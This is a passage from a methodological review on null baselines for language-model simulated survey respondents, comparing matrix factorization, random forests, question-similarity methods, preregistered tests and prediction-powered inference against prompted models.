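Nearest-neighbour methods work poorly when people have answered few of the same questions. If two people share only two yes-or-no questions and both answer at random, they match on both a quarter of the time. This is a serious problem in long-running surveys, which often drop questions after a year or two and ask only part of the sample some questions.

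### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization can connect people who answered none of the same questions. It starts from a table, which may have many empty entries, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. It then gives every person and every question a short vector (a list of numbers) and predicts each answer from the person's vector and the question's vector.

In the simplest version, each person has one number, called a factor, and each question has two, an offset and a loading. The offset reflects how popular the statement is overall, and the loading sets how strongly the factor affects the answer:

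log-odds of agreeing = offset + factor × loading

probability of agreeing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Take a question with an offset of −0.2 and a loading of 1.5. For a person with a factor of 0.8, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.0, which is a 73 percent probability of agreeing. Other people get different predictions for the same question:

| Person's factor | Log-odds | Probability of agreeing |
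|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.20 |

With longer vectors, the method multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. If the first person had a second factor of −0.5 and the question had a second loading of 0.4, the log-odds would fall by 0.2 and the probability would fall to 69 percent.

All these numbers are estimated from the answers. A common procedure starts with random values. It holds the questions' numbers fixed while it adjusts each person's factors to fit that person's answers, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the predictions stop improving. A penalty on large numbers limits how much two or three answers can affect a person's factors. It pulls the factors of people who answered few questions towards zero, where the prediction depends only on the offset.

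The method does not use the wording of the questions. A researcher who notices that abortion, prayer and euthanasia all have high loadings might name the factor "secularism", but the predictions would be the same if every column heading were a serial number. They would also stay the same if someone changed "a patient in agony" to "a patient in no pain" in the questionnaire file without collecting new answers.

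The method doesn't represent reasons either, so it cannot distinguish Anna from Ben if they have given the same answers. If the survey had already asked many people about painless patients, disability and the right to refuse treatment, a factor might capture whether people care most about suffering or autonomy. Predictions for Anna and Ben would improve, but they would still come from patterns in other people's answers. Matrix factorization is therefore a demanding null baseline, since it can predict answers that depend on people's reasons without representing those reasons.

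### A factorization that reads the questions

Kim and Lee built a model related to matrix factorization that also uses the wording of the questions. The current version of their paper uses answers from 68,846 respondents to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They reduced every answer to positive or negative.

Their model turns each question into 50 numbers by passing its text through Alpaca-7B, a small open language model from 2023, and then through a layer trained on the survey answers. Training also starts with 50 random numbers for each respondent and each survey year, and adjusts them to fit the answers. Further layers multiply and combine the three sets of numbers to produce the probability of a positive answer. Alpaca stays unchanged and never answers as a person, so the model is not a simulated respondent.

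Kim and Lee tested the model in three ways. To imitate skipped answers, they hid a random tenth of individual answers. To imitate missing years, they hid all the answers for a tenth of the pairs of question and year. To imitate questions never asked, they hid all the answers to a tenth of the questions.

They scored the predictions by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive answer above a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The lookup table for the invented survey has an AUC of 0.71. In half of all possible pairs of one person who agrees and one who disagrees, the first is in group A and the second is in group B, so the table ranks them correctly. In another 42 percent of pairs, both people are in the same group, and these ties count as half correct.

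| Test | Kim and Lee's model | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped answers | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| Missing years | 0.862 | 0.807 |
| Questions never asked | 0.701 | not possible |

Matrix factorization, which uses no text, predicted skipped answers about as well as the language-model version. Kim and Lee themselves advise that conventional methods are adequate when a fairly complete table has scattered gaps.

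The gap is wider for missing years, but its size is uncertain. In a separate comparison, Kim and Lee report an AUC of 0.829 for their model and 0.728 for matrix factorization. Their matrix factorization had no question offset, and including one might have made it a stronger baseline. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from reading the questions. Adding the question text to matrix factorization in two different ways gave an AUC of 0.723 both times, slightly lower than without it. Their model's extra layers, which allow more complicated combinations of the numbers, may matter more.

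Matrix factorization that uses only answers cannot predict responses to a question that nobody has answered, because it estimates the numbers representing each question from people's answers to it. A version that also uses the question text could estimate those numbers from the wording.

### What a high AUC contains

An AUC that pools questions, like a pooled correlation, can be high merely because the predictions reflect how popular each statement is, so an AUC of 0.86 does not necessarily show detailed knowledge of individuals. If 90 percent of people agree with one statement and 10 percent with another, a predictor that gives everyone 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second has an AUC of 0.90.

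Kim and Lee's experiment suggests that this matters for their results. They shuffled the respondents' vectors, so that the model predicted each person's answers from someone else's vector. On missing years, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720. If the AUC had measured only differences between people, it should have fallen to about 0.5. Roughly three-fifths of the model's advantage over random guessing therefore remained without any correct information about the individual (own calculation).

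A fairer baseline for the missing-year test is therefore an AUC of at least 0.72. Relative to 0.72, matrix factorization (0.807) achieved about 60 percent of the gain that Kim and Lee's model (0.862) did (own calculation). The AUC of 0.701 on questions never asked is also hard to interpret, because a model could score well above 0.5 by guessing which new statements most people would support.

Kim and Lee also estimated the share of the population that would give a positive answer in each missing year. Their model's average error was 3.8 percentage points. A trend line fitted to each question's results in other years, using no information about individuals, had an average error of 3.0 points. The model did better when only two other years were available, with an error of 4.7 points compared with 5.5 for the trend line.

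### Ten other answers in a prompt

Kim and Lee also prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as participants in the 2018 survey. One prompt gave 15 personal characteristics, including age, income, religion and party. A second added the person's answers to ten randomly chosen questions, and a third added the ten answers that correlated most strongly with the target question.

Among the prompted models, GPT-4o did best on skipped answers, getting 70.3 percent right when given the ten most correlated answers. Gemini got 70.1 percent right with the same prompt. Neither model did better with demographics alone or with random answers. Kim and Lee's own model got 78.7 percent right, and it also beat both prompted models on missing years. Kim and Lee did not include the majority answer as a benchmark for individual predictions, so it is unclear how much the prompted models gained from the personal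 information.

On questions never asked, GPT-4o's accuracy was again 70.3 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the trained model. But GPT-4o was given the ten answers most correlated with each question, and finding those requires existing answers to that question, which a researcher with a new question would not have.

Both prompted models are now old. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on personalized language models, tested GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. It used data from four Pew Research Center surveys and the General Social Survey, and kept the 200 people in each who had answered the most questions. It gave GPT-5 a profile written from a person's demographics and ten of their answers. Adding the five past answers most relevant to the target question raised accuracy in all five surveys, by between 4 and 12 percentage points.

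| Survey | GPT-5, profile only | GPT-5, five relevant answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 0.539 | 0.638 |
| Trust in science | 0.617 | 0.700 |
| Family and relationships | 0.495 | 0.617 |
| Economic inequality | 0.457 | 0.521 |
| General Social Survey | 0.469 | 0.511 |

So language models can use a person's other answers, at least when those answers are closely related to the question. Comparing a model with a baseline that has the same answers shows how well the model uses them.

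### Language models and a random forest in Taiwan

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, made that comparison with a national telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's elections of January 2024. They divided its questions into 28 that the predictors could see and 14 for them to predict. Following Converse's idea of constraint, they made sure that each of the 14 had at least one related question among the 28. For example, the predictors could use a respondent's views on the pace of independence and unification to predict where that respondent would fall on a scale between the two.

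Three open language models answered as each respondent. The prompt contained the person's demographic profile, all 28 answers, the 14 new questions and the share of the population that chose each option. Ku and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to five demographic variables, and a random forest to the same variables plus the 28 answers. The forest uses the same information as collaborative filtering, without representing any reasons, but it is not strictly collaborative filtering because it is trained separately for each question.

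| Predictor | Exact accuracy | Gain over majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 46.6% | – |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 5.5 |
| Random forest with other answers | 58.3% | 11.7 |

Demographics barely improved on the majority answer, while the forest with other answers improved on it by nearly 12 points. The change of method from regression to forest may explain part of this difference. But in Chen and colleagues' American data, where both methods used the same traits, the forest did worse than the regression, so the 28 answers are probably the main cause of the difference.

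Ku and colleagues write that the best language model reached roughly 90 percent of the "supervised ceiling" (52.1 divided by 58.3). By the same calculation, the majority answer reaches 80 percent. The forest beat the majority answer by 11.7 points, while Qwen3.5 beat it by 5.5, or 47 percent of the forest's gain. Gemma achieved about 9 percent of that gain. The forest's score isn't a true ceiling, because a better method or a larger sample might beat it.

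The majority answer is an especially fair floor here because the prompt gave the language models the population's answer shares. A model could have scored 46.6 percent by naming the most common answer to each question and ignoring everything about the person. The models were zero-shot in that they had no individual examples to learn from, but they did have a summary of real answers to the questions they were predicting. The forest still had a large advantage, with up to about 960 examples, and a researcher without such examples could not fit it.

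The results also varied widely by subject. The column for language models is an average of the three.

| Subject | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party is best on welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Trust in institutions | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Trend in relations with China | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Economic outlook | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for a presidential candidate | 24.7% | 33.4% |
| Independence or unification | 23.3% | 56.1% |

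Ku and colleagues interpret this ranking as evidence of constraint, with attitudes tied to party the easiest to predict. Raw accuracy can't establish that, because the questions aren't equally easy to guess. The last question and the candidate question have eleven options, the trust question has four, and the most common answer is much more popular on some questions than on others. A better measure would be the gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common answer to each question.

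The question on independence alone accounts for more than a quarter of the average gap between the language models and the forest (own calculation). Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss predicted a wider spread of positions than the real answers showed, while the forest predicted a narrower one. If many Taiwanese chose a point near the middle of the scale, the language models may have placed too many people away from it because of their other political answers. That would resemble the exaggerated party differences that Bang and colleagues found in American surveys.

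### Whether collaborative filtering suits surveys

A sceptic might call collaborative filtering an unfair baseline for surveys because it was designed for shops and film services with millions of users and huge catalogues. Surveys have fewer respondents, fewer answers from each, and answer options that are not ratings.

The first requirement, though, is that many people respond to the same items, and surveys meet it better than film services do. Li and colleagues note that survey respondents typically all answer the same questions and that the answers are correlated. Their method depends on this. *Aplaud* first fine-tunes a language model on everyone's answers, which yields a shared set of directions for adjusting the model. It then learns a small table of numbers for each person that reweights those directions. The paper describes this as a form of factorization, in which people differ mainly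 in how they combine the shared directions.

Matrix factorization can also work with small samples. Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, tried it on tables of about 50 people and 100 images or short clips, which people rated for safety, artistic appeal or humour. They used the ratings to predict which of two items each person would prefer. With only eight ratings per person, the predictions beat a coin toss, by nearly 20 percent in the best case. But average ratings would also beat a coin toss if nearly everyone found the same clips funnier, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from predicting individual taste.

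Predictions tend to improve with more answers from each person. Kim and Lee report that their model reached an AUC of 0.83 with 50 questions and a peak of 0.88 with 200. With very few answers, personalization can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues kept only a tenth of each person's training data on gender and leadership, which left two or three answers, their personalized model was 63.3 percent accurate, compared with 65.2 percent for a fine-tuned model that treated everyone alike. A baseline with a suitable penalty reduces this risk by keeping predictions close to the average until there is enough evidence.

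Questions with more than two answer options are a minor obstacle for collaborative filtering. A researcher can group each question's options into two sides, as Kim and Lee did, though this ignores how strongly people agree. She can also give each option its own offset and loadings, much as multinomial regression does.

The method can predict answers for new respondents if they have answered some of the questions. It keeps the numbers it has already estimated for each question fixed and estimates the new person's factors from their answers, so it can use the same past answers that go into a digital twin's prompt.

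Collaborative filtering would therefore be a fair baseline for *Aplaud* whenever other people's answers to the test questions were available. All the baselines Li and colleagues list are language models. With Llama 2 7B as its base, their best version beat GPT-5 given five relevant answers on three of the five surveys, nearly tied on economic inequality, and lost on the General Social Survey by 39.7 percent to 51.1 percent. These comparisons can't show whether any of the models would beat matrix factorization or simply predicting the majority answer.

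Collaborative filtering can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered, because the question has no column in the table of responses. A baseline for a new question has to use the question's wording.

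## New questions and small samples

Methods that learn from answers have little or no data in two common situations. A new question has no past answers, and a small survey leaves most demographic cells nearly empty.

Language models can answer in both situations because their input includes the question's wording. This is the strongest case for simulated respondents, since many people who want them are still choosing questions for a survey that has not started. But using the wording doesn't require simulating a person. Kim and Lee's model, which doesn't simulate people, reached an AUC of 0.701 on questions never asked. The natural null baseline for a new question is a much simpler method that finds the most similarly worded questions the person has already answered, then copies or averages those answers.

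### Measuring how similar two questions are

To compare wordings, a researcher first turns each question into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. There are usually hundreds of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in a and b, and |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

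In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers, and a person has answered two questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Question | Embedding | Similarity to new question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: A doctor should be allowed to end the life of a dying patient who asks for it | (4, 3) | – | ? |
| Dying patients should be free to choose when they die | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 4 |
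| The government should spend more on hospitals | (4, −3) | 0.28 | 1 |

All three embeddings have a length of 5. The similarity to the question about dying patients is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the similarity to the one about hospitals is (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) ÷ 25, or 0.28. Copying the answer to the most similar question predicts a 4. Averaging both answers, weighted by similarity, predicts (0.96 × 4 + 0.28 × 1) ÷ 1.24, or about 3.3.

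This is a nearest-neighbour method in which the neighbours are questions instead of people. It doesn't use other respondents' answers, so it works even in a survey with one respondent.

The method also fails when a small change in wording matters a lot. A question about a patient in no pain is worded much like the one about dying patients, so the method would copy Anna's and Ben's earlier answers and predict that both agree.

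### Correlations that follow from wording

The idea that wording alone might predict survey results is older than today's language models. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) point out that someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will probably give "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same rating. They argue that many correlations in management surveys arise in a similar way. An employee who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", and the correlation may reflect what the sentences mean more than anything about the employees. They call this the semantic theory of survey response.

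To test it, Arnulf and colleagues mainly used latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of sentence embeddings. It counts how often each word occurs in each document and compresses the counts into a vector for each word. In one such system, "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" have a cosine similarity of 0.80 even though they share no words, while "the radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" have a similarity of only 0.01. Arnulf and colleagues built their vectors from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and added a second measure from a dictionary-like database. They then checked how well the similarity between each pair of survey items accounted for the correlation between people's answers to them.

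| Survey and respondents | Variance in correlations explained by similarity | After adding which scales the items belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, 1,649 people at a financial company | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership and motivation, 255 research agency staff | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership and motivation, 981 armed forces staff | 47% | 87% |
| Personality test, 5,332 business students | 0.4% | – |

The paper's headline range of 60 to 86 percent therefore depends partly on knowing how the researchers had grouped the items. Because the algorithms rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, Arnulf and colleagues also used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs of items should correlate negatively. In the first survey, this correctly identified 255 of 264 negative correlations. All of these percentages come from regressions fitted to the same correlations that they explain,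 not from tests on held-out data.

Even so, 47 to 79 percent is a lot to explain without knowing anything about the respondents. Arnulf and colleagues had expected the failure on the personality test, because developers of such tests often choose items that cover a wide range of behaviour instead of near-synonyms. Better embeddings may extend the approach. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that newer embeddings recovered the value dimensions of a personal values questionnaire about as well as human data do.

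The theory covers only how answers go together. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that the theory is not meant to predict how high people will score. It can suggest that someone who likes their job will not want to quit, but not how many people like their jobs. A question-similarity baseline has the same gap, because its only information about the popularity of a new statement comes from the answers it copies.

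### Two surveys about vehicles

A language model that receives some of a person's answers could likewise do well by matching the wording of questions. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested this in October 2026 with two surveys. They used 22 questions and 500 randomly chosen respondents from a survey about automated cars, and 21 questions and 426 respondents from one about light electric vehicles.

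They shuffled the questions for each person, kept about 20, 50 or 80 percent of the person's answers and hid the rest. At 20 percent, a predictor had only about four answers to go on. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small the kept answers and told the models to answer the hidden questions consistently with them.

The two baselines used a method called Semagent. For each possible answer to a hidden question, it combines the answer and the statement into a sentence, such as "I agree that using the car would be enjoyable". It then picks the answer whose sentence is most similar to one formed from the person's known answers. One baseline used embeddings from SBERT, a small open model, and the other used Google's Gemini embeddings.

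The researchers scored predictions of the hidden answers by weighted kappa, a skill score based on squared error. A score of zero is no better than pairing predictions and answers at random, and a score of one is perfect. The table lists the models that beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin.

| Survey | 20% of answers known | 50% known | 80% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | All three | All three | All three |
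| Light electric vehicles | None | Gemini, GPT | Gemini |

The baselines caught up with the language models on light electric vehicles when 20 percent of the answers were known. In that condition, the Gemini embeddings also reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better than any of the language models did, with a similarity to the human pattern of 0.95, compared with 0.87 to 0.91. On automated cars, the language models reproduced the pattern much better, at 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the Gemini embeddings.

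According to the paper's discussion, the language models beat the baselines in all other conditions. The significance tests support a weaker claim, since Mistral never clearly beat the baselines on electric vehicles. The missing significance at 80 percent may be partly because each person had only about four hidden answers to score.

Where the models beat the baselines, the gap could be large. With half the answers known, the better baseline had a kappa of 0.41 on automated cars and 0.38 on electric vehicles. The three models scored between 0.54 and 0.62 in a separate check of prompt wording on 100 respondents, though the paper does not say which survey this check used. Taking a vote among the answers to several similar questions, instead of copying the answer to one, raised the SBERT baseline's kappa on automated cars from 0.34 to as much as 0.42. It hardly changed the Gemini baseline, so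 copying from a single question does not explain the models' lead on automated cars.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that training data may explain the difference between the surveys. The automated-car data are public and the subject is widely studied, while the electric-vehicle data are not online. The baselines did about equally well on both surveys, so the automated-car questions were apparently no easier to predict from wording. But the two surveys differ in many ways, and general knowledge about attitudes to automated cars could have helped the models as much as memorized data could.

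Hundreds of people had answered every question, so the researchers could also have easily added a baseline that predicts each question's average answer or uses collaborative filtering, but they did not. The study appears to compute kappa over all the questions together, so good guesses about which statements are popular would raise a language model's score. The similarity baselines cannot make such guesses, so the model's lead over them may not come from better inferences about individuals.

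### Questions that really are new

Researchers can imitate a new question by hiding the answers to an existing one, but the model may have seen the results in training. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* avoids this problem by registering GPT-4.1's predictions in July 2026, before an annual survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county asked 22 new questions. Each simulated respondent had the demographic profile and 258 earlier answers of a participant from 2025.

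The model ranked the questions by average answer much more accurately than two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.22 and 0.19. This is good evidence that a language model can improve on such baselines when a question has no past answers. The model's predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 14 of the 22 questions.

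Some of the model's errors were large. It predicted that 64 percent of people had opened their windows in the past day, when 37.5 percent had. It also did poorly at ranking the questions by how much people disagreed about them, with a correlation of 0.31. Rankings from two random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.92, so noise in the human data can't explain the model's poor result. Because the 2026 survey interviewed a different sample of people, the study tests predictions about the population and its groups, not about individuals.

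Verasight, a polling firm, has run similar tests on national political questions. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulated ones fail. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report the latest test in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They drew 1,000 profiles from census data and assigned each a party, an ideology and a past vote, using regressions fitted to about 15,000 Verasight respondents. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each answer to 16 questions. The error below is the average gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and real share for each answer.

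| Question | Error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether the Iran operation was a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Considering a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors on the first two questions were close to what another real poll of 1,000 people would produce. Across all 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced it only from 6.8 to 6.7, because more simulated answers do not correct a biased model.

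Familiarity is only part of the explanation. The error was modest for the Iran operation, even though it was recent, and large for DC statehood, which is an old issue. Morris and colleagues point to party, which predicts presidential approval far better than it predicts whether someone has followed the news. Their prompt may also account for some of the gap in error between familiar and unfamiliar questions, because they instructed the model to expect 18 to 35 percent "don't know" answers on unfamiliar policies but only 2 to 5 percent on presidential approval.

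For a question that pollsters ask every week, the baseline to beat is the latest published poll. That poll is free, and a model that is off by two percentage points may be no more accurate than copying it.

Success on familiar questions is a poor guide to success on new ones, as an earlier Verasight test shows. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), the best of four setups using GPT-4o or GPT-5 came within one point on the vote for Congress. The same setup was the worst of the four on presidential approval, so a researcher who chose it for its accuracy on voting intentions would have been misled about approval. An estimate of immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 points.

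### Whether the comparison is fair

When researchers have answers to a question, they disagree about whether comparing a zero-shot model with a baseline trained on those answers is fair. Ku and colleagues attribute their random forest's lead to its training on answers from roughly 960 people, and they find it more noteworthy that a zero-shot language model came within about six points. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) calls the comparison "deliberately asymmetric". On this view, the trained model shows how much the respondents' traits can predict, and its win does not mean it is the better method.

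However, zero-shot models may have had answers too, because their training text may include the survey's published results. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge this about the 2017 German election, whose results are widely available online. A model could use vote shares memorized in training instead of predicting how a particular person would vote.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* tested for such recall by asking three models directly for published survey figures, with the option of answering "unknown". The models declined all 180 requests. In a related check, naming the survey did not make their estimates more accurate. The real share of crime victims was 3.9 percent, while the estimate was 8.4 percent without the survey's name and 10.1 percent with it. The paper concludes that the models were not reproducing tables from memory,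 but may still have adjusted a partly remembered figure.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (2026) uses a different sign of recall. If models had memorized a survey, their estimates for individual countries should be almost exact. This test would also miss a survey that models remembered only approximately.

Timing gives better protection. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes the German election of February 2025 because some of the models it tests, or their training data, were released before the survey took place. Preregistration, as in Baltimore, is stricter still, because it puts the predictions on record before anyone has answered.

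How each method got its information doesn't matter to someone who needs predictions. A company with 960 answers to a question has no reason to ignore them just to make the comparison with a language model fair. If a company has no answers yet, it needs to know how many it would have to collect before the random forest became the better choice.

### How many answers a model is worth

A researcher can answer this with a learning curve. She fits the baseline to a small random sample of human answers, scores it on held-out people, and repeats this with larger and larger samples. She then finds the sample size at which the baseline scores the same as the language model. That number is the model's human-answer equivalence.

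The lookup table's curve in the invented survey follows from the formulas for sparse cells. With n people in each group, the table's expected one-option Brier score is 0.20 + 0.20/n, where 0.20 is the table's best possible score and 0.20/n is the expected increase from sampling error.

| Answers collected | People per group | Lookup table's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.240 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.220 |
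| 40 | 20 | 0.210 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.2025 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.2008 |

A zero-shot model that misses both groups' true shares by 10 points has a Brier score of 0.20 + 0.1², or 0.21, so it predicts as well as a two-cell table built from 40 answers. A model that misses by 5 points predicts as well as one built from 160. If the table needed 20 cells, matching the first model would take about 400 answers, since each cell would need its own 20 people. Smoothing or regression would lower that number by sharing information between cells.

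Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how predictions of self-rated health improve with more training data. Predictions from a model trained on 100 people's answers correlated with real answers at 0.33. The correlation rose to 0.46 with 1,000 answers and 0.49 with 5,000. GPT-5-mini reached 0.443 without any, so it predicted about as well as a model trained on several hundred answers, and perhaps close to 1,000.

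The measure becomes unstable where the curve is flat. In the same figures, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.49 takes another 4,000 answers, so a small change in a model's score can multiply the number of answers it appears to be worth. That number also depends on the question, the score used and the baseline. The same model is worth fewer answers when the baseline is more efficient.

The method also works outside surveys. *GenZ* (2025) predicted the vectors that collaborative filtering would assign to films, using only the films' descriptions. The predictions were about as accurate as vectors estimated from roughly 4,000 user ratings.

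Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a similar phrase for a different quantity, the size of the real sample that would estimate a population average as reliably as the model does. Thousands of simulated answers give a very narrow margin of error around a wrong average, so Huang, Wu and Wang look for the largest number of simulated answers they can use. They widen the margin by a fixed factor and find the largest number for which it still contains the human average on most questions with known results. They then divide that number by a factor that accounts for the widening.

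On 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o was worth about as much as a sample of 58 people, the most of eight models. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, a sample of that size typically misses the true percentage by nearly 7 points (own calculation). On school mathematics questions, where the models had to estimate how many pupils would answer correctly, each was worth about 20 people or fewer. The eight models included GPT-5 mini but no frontier model from 2026.

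### Spending a small number of human answers

A researcher who can afford 100 interviews doesn't have to choose between them and a language model. She can have the model predict the answers of a much larger group, then use the interviews to measure and remove its average error. This is called rectification, or prediction-powered inference:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the large group) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) among the people interviewed

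The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At zero, the estimate is simply the average of the interviews.

Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of 10,000 people agree with a statement. Among the 100 people interviewed, it predicts 72 percent, but only 61 percent agree. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 70 + (61 − 72), or 59 percent. The model's bias affects both the 70 and the 72, so it cancels out on average.

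Good predictions also make the estimate more precise, because the interviews only have to measure the model's errors instead of all the variation in people's answers. Wei and Zhu give an approximation for when the large group is far larger than the number of interviews and the predictions are well calibrated:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of interviews and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain. In the invented survey, the true group shares explain a sixth of the variation, so 100 interviews become as precise as 120. GPT-5-mini's correlation of 0.443 on self-rated health would make 100 interviews as precise as about 124 (own calculation). Its predictions are as useful as several hundred training answers for guessing individuals' health, but only as useful as about 24 extra interviews for estimating average health.

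Across 83 questions on opinions and health, Wei and Zhu found that models trained on real answers increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7 to 12 percent. Language models also helped, but less.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) studied how best to use the interviews. They estimated average daily calorie intake from a health survey and average answers to two Pew questions, one on living standards and one on the Supreme Court. They simulated answers with GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and used 100 human answers for the correction. Error in this table is the distance from the true average, as a percentage of that average.

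| How the model made its predictions | Average error before correction | Average error after correction | Largest gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a demographic profile | 55.6% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| From a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| After fine-tuning on the survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| After fine-tuning on other opinion surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

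Before correction, every method did worse on average than a baseline that used no language model and had an average error of 24.1 percent. The baseline used each person's diet from another day for the health survey and random answers for the Pew questions.

Correction greatly improves the estimates, but most of the improvement comes from the 100 interviews. The largest gain from adding the language models, 14.2 percent, makes 100 interviews as precise as 114. This reduces the typical error by only about 6 percent compared with using the interviews alone (own calculation). The researchers chose λ, the weight given to the language models, to minimize the estimate's variance. It was low, averaging 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With λ fixed at 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than those from the interviews alone.

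Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers from the health survey between fine-tuning and correction. They could not use the same answers for both, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. The error was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Giving more to fine-tuning increased the effective sample size but also increased the error and made the results less certain.

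They recommend using most of a limited budget for correction if the goal is a population average. For a model that can answer follow-up questions, they recommend using all of it for fine-tuning, because correction adjusts only the final estimate, not the individual simulated answers.

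## Baselines for group and population distributions

Researchers often want to know what share of a population, or of each group in it, would choose each option. A simulation can get those shares right while getting most individuals' answers wrong, so the shares need their own baselines.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Total variation distance adds up the gaps between real and predicted shares and halves the sum:

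TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here P is the real distribution and Q is the predicted one. The formula halves the sum because any excess on one option is matched by a shortfall on others, so the sum counts each error twice. In the invented survey, 60 percent agree and 40 percent disagree. If a model predicts 80 and 20, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20), or 0.20, so a fifth of the simulated respondents would have to switch answers to match the real distribution.

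Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

In the same example, M is 70 and 30 percent, the two sums are 0.023 and 0.026, and the divergence is 0.024. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.16 here.

A 20-point error can have a divergence of only 0.024, which looks negligible. Chen and colleagues, whose models never beat a lookup table at predicting individuals' answers, say that divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 essentially match the human distribution. But on an evenly split yes-or-no question, even a divergence of 0.011 would mean an error of more than 10 points (own calculation).

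When people can tick several options, the percentages no longer add up to 100. Researchers then usually average the error, in percentage points, over the options.

### Five baselines

These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to beat:

- Equal shares gives every option the same percentage. In the invented survey, it misses group A by 30 points and group B by 10.
- The national table gives every group the shares of the whole population, which misses each group by 20 points.
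- The previous wave gives each group its own shares from the last time the survey ran. If agreement has since risen by 5 points in both groups, it misses each by 5.
- A direct request asks the language model what percentage of the group would choose each option, without simulating anybody.
- A second human sample asks new people from the same groups. With 250 people in each, it would miss by about 2 points on average (own calculation).

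The order is only a rule of thumb. Equal shares and the national table are both off by an average of 20 points here, and last year's figures poorly predict a habit that is spreading quickly.

Asking the model directly for the percentages tests only whether simulating respondents adds anything to what the same model can estimate without them. It is not strictly a null baseline, because nobody knows what the model bases its percentages on. The second human sample is a practical ceiling, because the survey that supplies the "real" shares also has sampling error.

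### Scores against equal shares

Early models often did little more than spread their answers evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked models 25 census questions without giving them a respondent profile, and averaged the answers over different orders of the options to remove the bias towards the letter A. The averaged answers were fairly balanced on every question, although real answers are split almost evenly on a person's sex and very unevenly on whether the person gave birth in the past year. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the US population, or of any state, than to an even split across the options.

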